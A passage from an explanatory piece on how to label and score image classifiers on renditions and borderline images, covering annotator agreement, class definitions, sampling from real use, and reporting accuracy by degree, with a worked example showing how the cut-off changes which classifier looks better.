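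The texture rule suited its purpose of testing whether a network trained on detailed textures could recognise objects without them. The rule used by Volkov and colleagues seems more suitable for testing whether a classifier understands depictions.

People could apply the texture rule fairly consistently. One annotator labelled the web images at 750 to 1,000 an hour. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93%. The vote appears to include the original label, which would make a match more likely. All three annotators co-wrote the study and knew the guide well, so outside annotators might agree less often.

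The borderline group is sizeable. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R pictures that the team labelled by hand, 119 were ambiguous, 859 were renditions and 22 were natural. At web scale, switching from strict to default thresholds raised the classifiers' estimated share of renditions from 7.9% to 13.9%. The texture rule was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the level of confidence the classifiers needed to meet each threshold.

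### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps to settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring human agreement | Whether people accept the label | Depends on the people and the question |
| Writing class definitions | How to treat borderline items consistently | The line may be in the wrong place |
| Sampling from real use | Which variations users meet | Finds few rare but important cases |
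| Reporting by degree | How results change as items become less familiar or clear | Needs a trustworthy scale |

Human agreement is a good check for everyday objects, but it is not an upper limit on quality. In an earlier case study that Volkov and colleagues describe, trained annotators reviewed difficult images where GPT-4o's answers differed from theirs. About half the time, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. Showing people a model's suggestions can help them catch mistakes, but it may also lead them to adopt the model's errors.

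Written definitions make labels more consistent and show others where each class's boundaries are, but one wrong definition affects every image in its class. Volkov and colleagues based theirs on ImageNet's test images, and warn that the definitions may not match the training images. A classifier could then score lower for having learned the meaning used in the training images.

The most direct way to find out which variations matter is to sample from real use. A machine that sorts recycling has to recognise crushed and dirty bottles but not watercolours of bottles, so a tester can collect a random sample of the items that reach the machine instead of guessing which variations to include. The sample needs regular updates because objects change. ImageNet's pictures date from 2012 or earlier, and Volkov and colleagues note that some may no longer represent their classes well. People still have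 to label the sample, and the tester has to search separately for rare items that would be dangerous to misclassify, such as a bottle containing acid.

Reporting accuracy by degree of variation avoids having to choose a single cut-off for which variations count. Volkov and colleagues did a simple version of this by separately scoring images marked as renditions. Among images with one label, accuracy on renditions was 9.8 percentage points below the overall figure for EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, and 2.3 points below for GPT-5.4. There were only 410 renditions, so the difference for GPT-5.4 is about one standard error.

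The choice of cut-off can even change which classifier looks better. Suppose a tester has 1,000 sketches and groups them by the share of people who accept the label:

| People who accept the label | Sketches | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 600 | 85% | 80% |
| 70% to 89% | 200 | 70% | 72% |
| 50% to 69% | 200 | 40% | 60% |

If the tester drops the sketches with less than 70% agreement, A scores 81% and B scores 78%. If she keeps them all, A scores 73% and B scores 74%. A is better on clear sketches, while B agrees with the majority more often on doubtful ones, and a single average would hide this difference. B's advantage matters only if the majority's label is right for the doubtful sketches.
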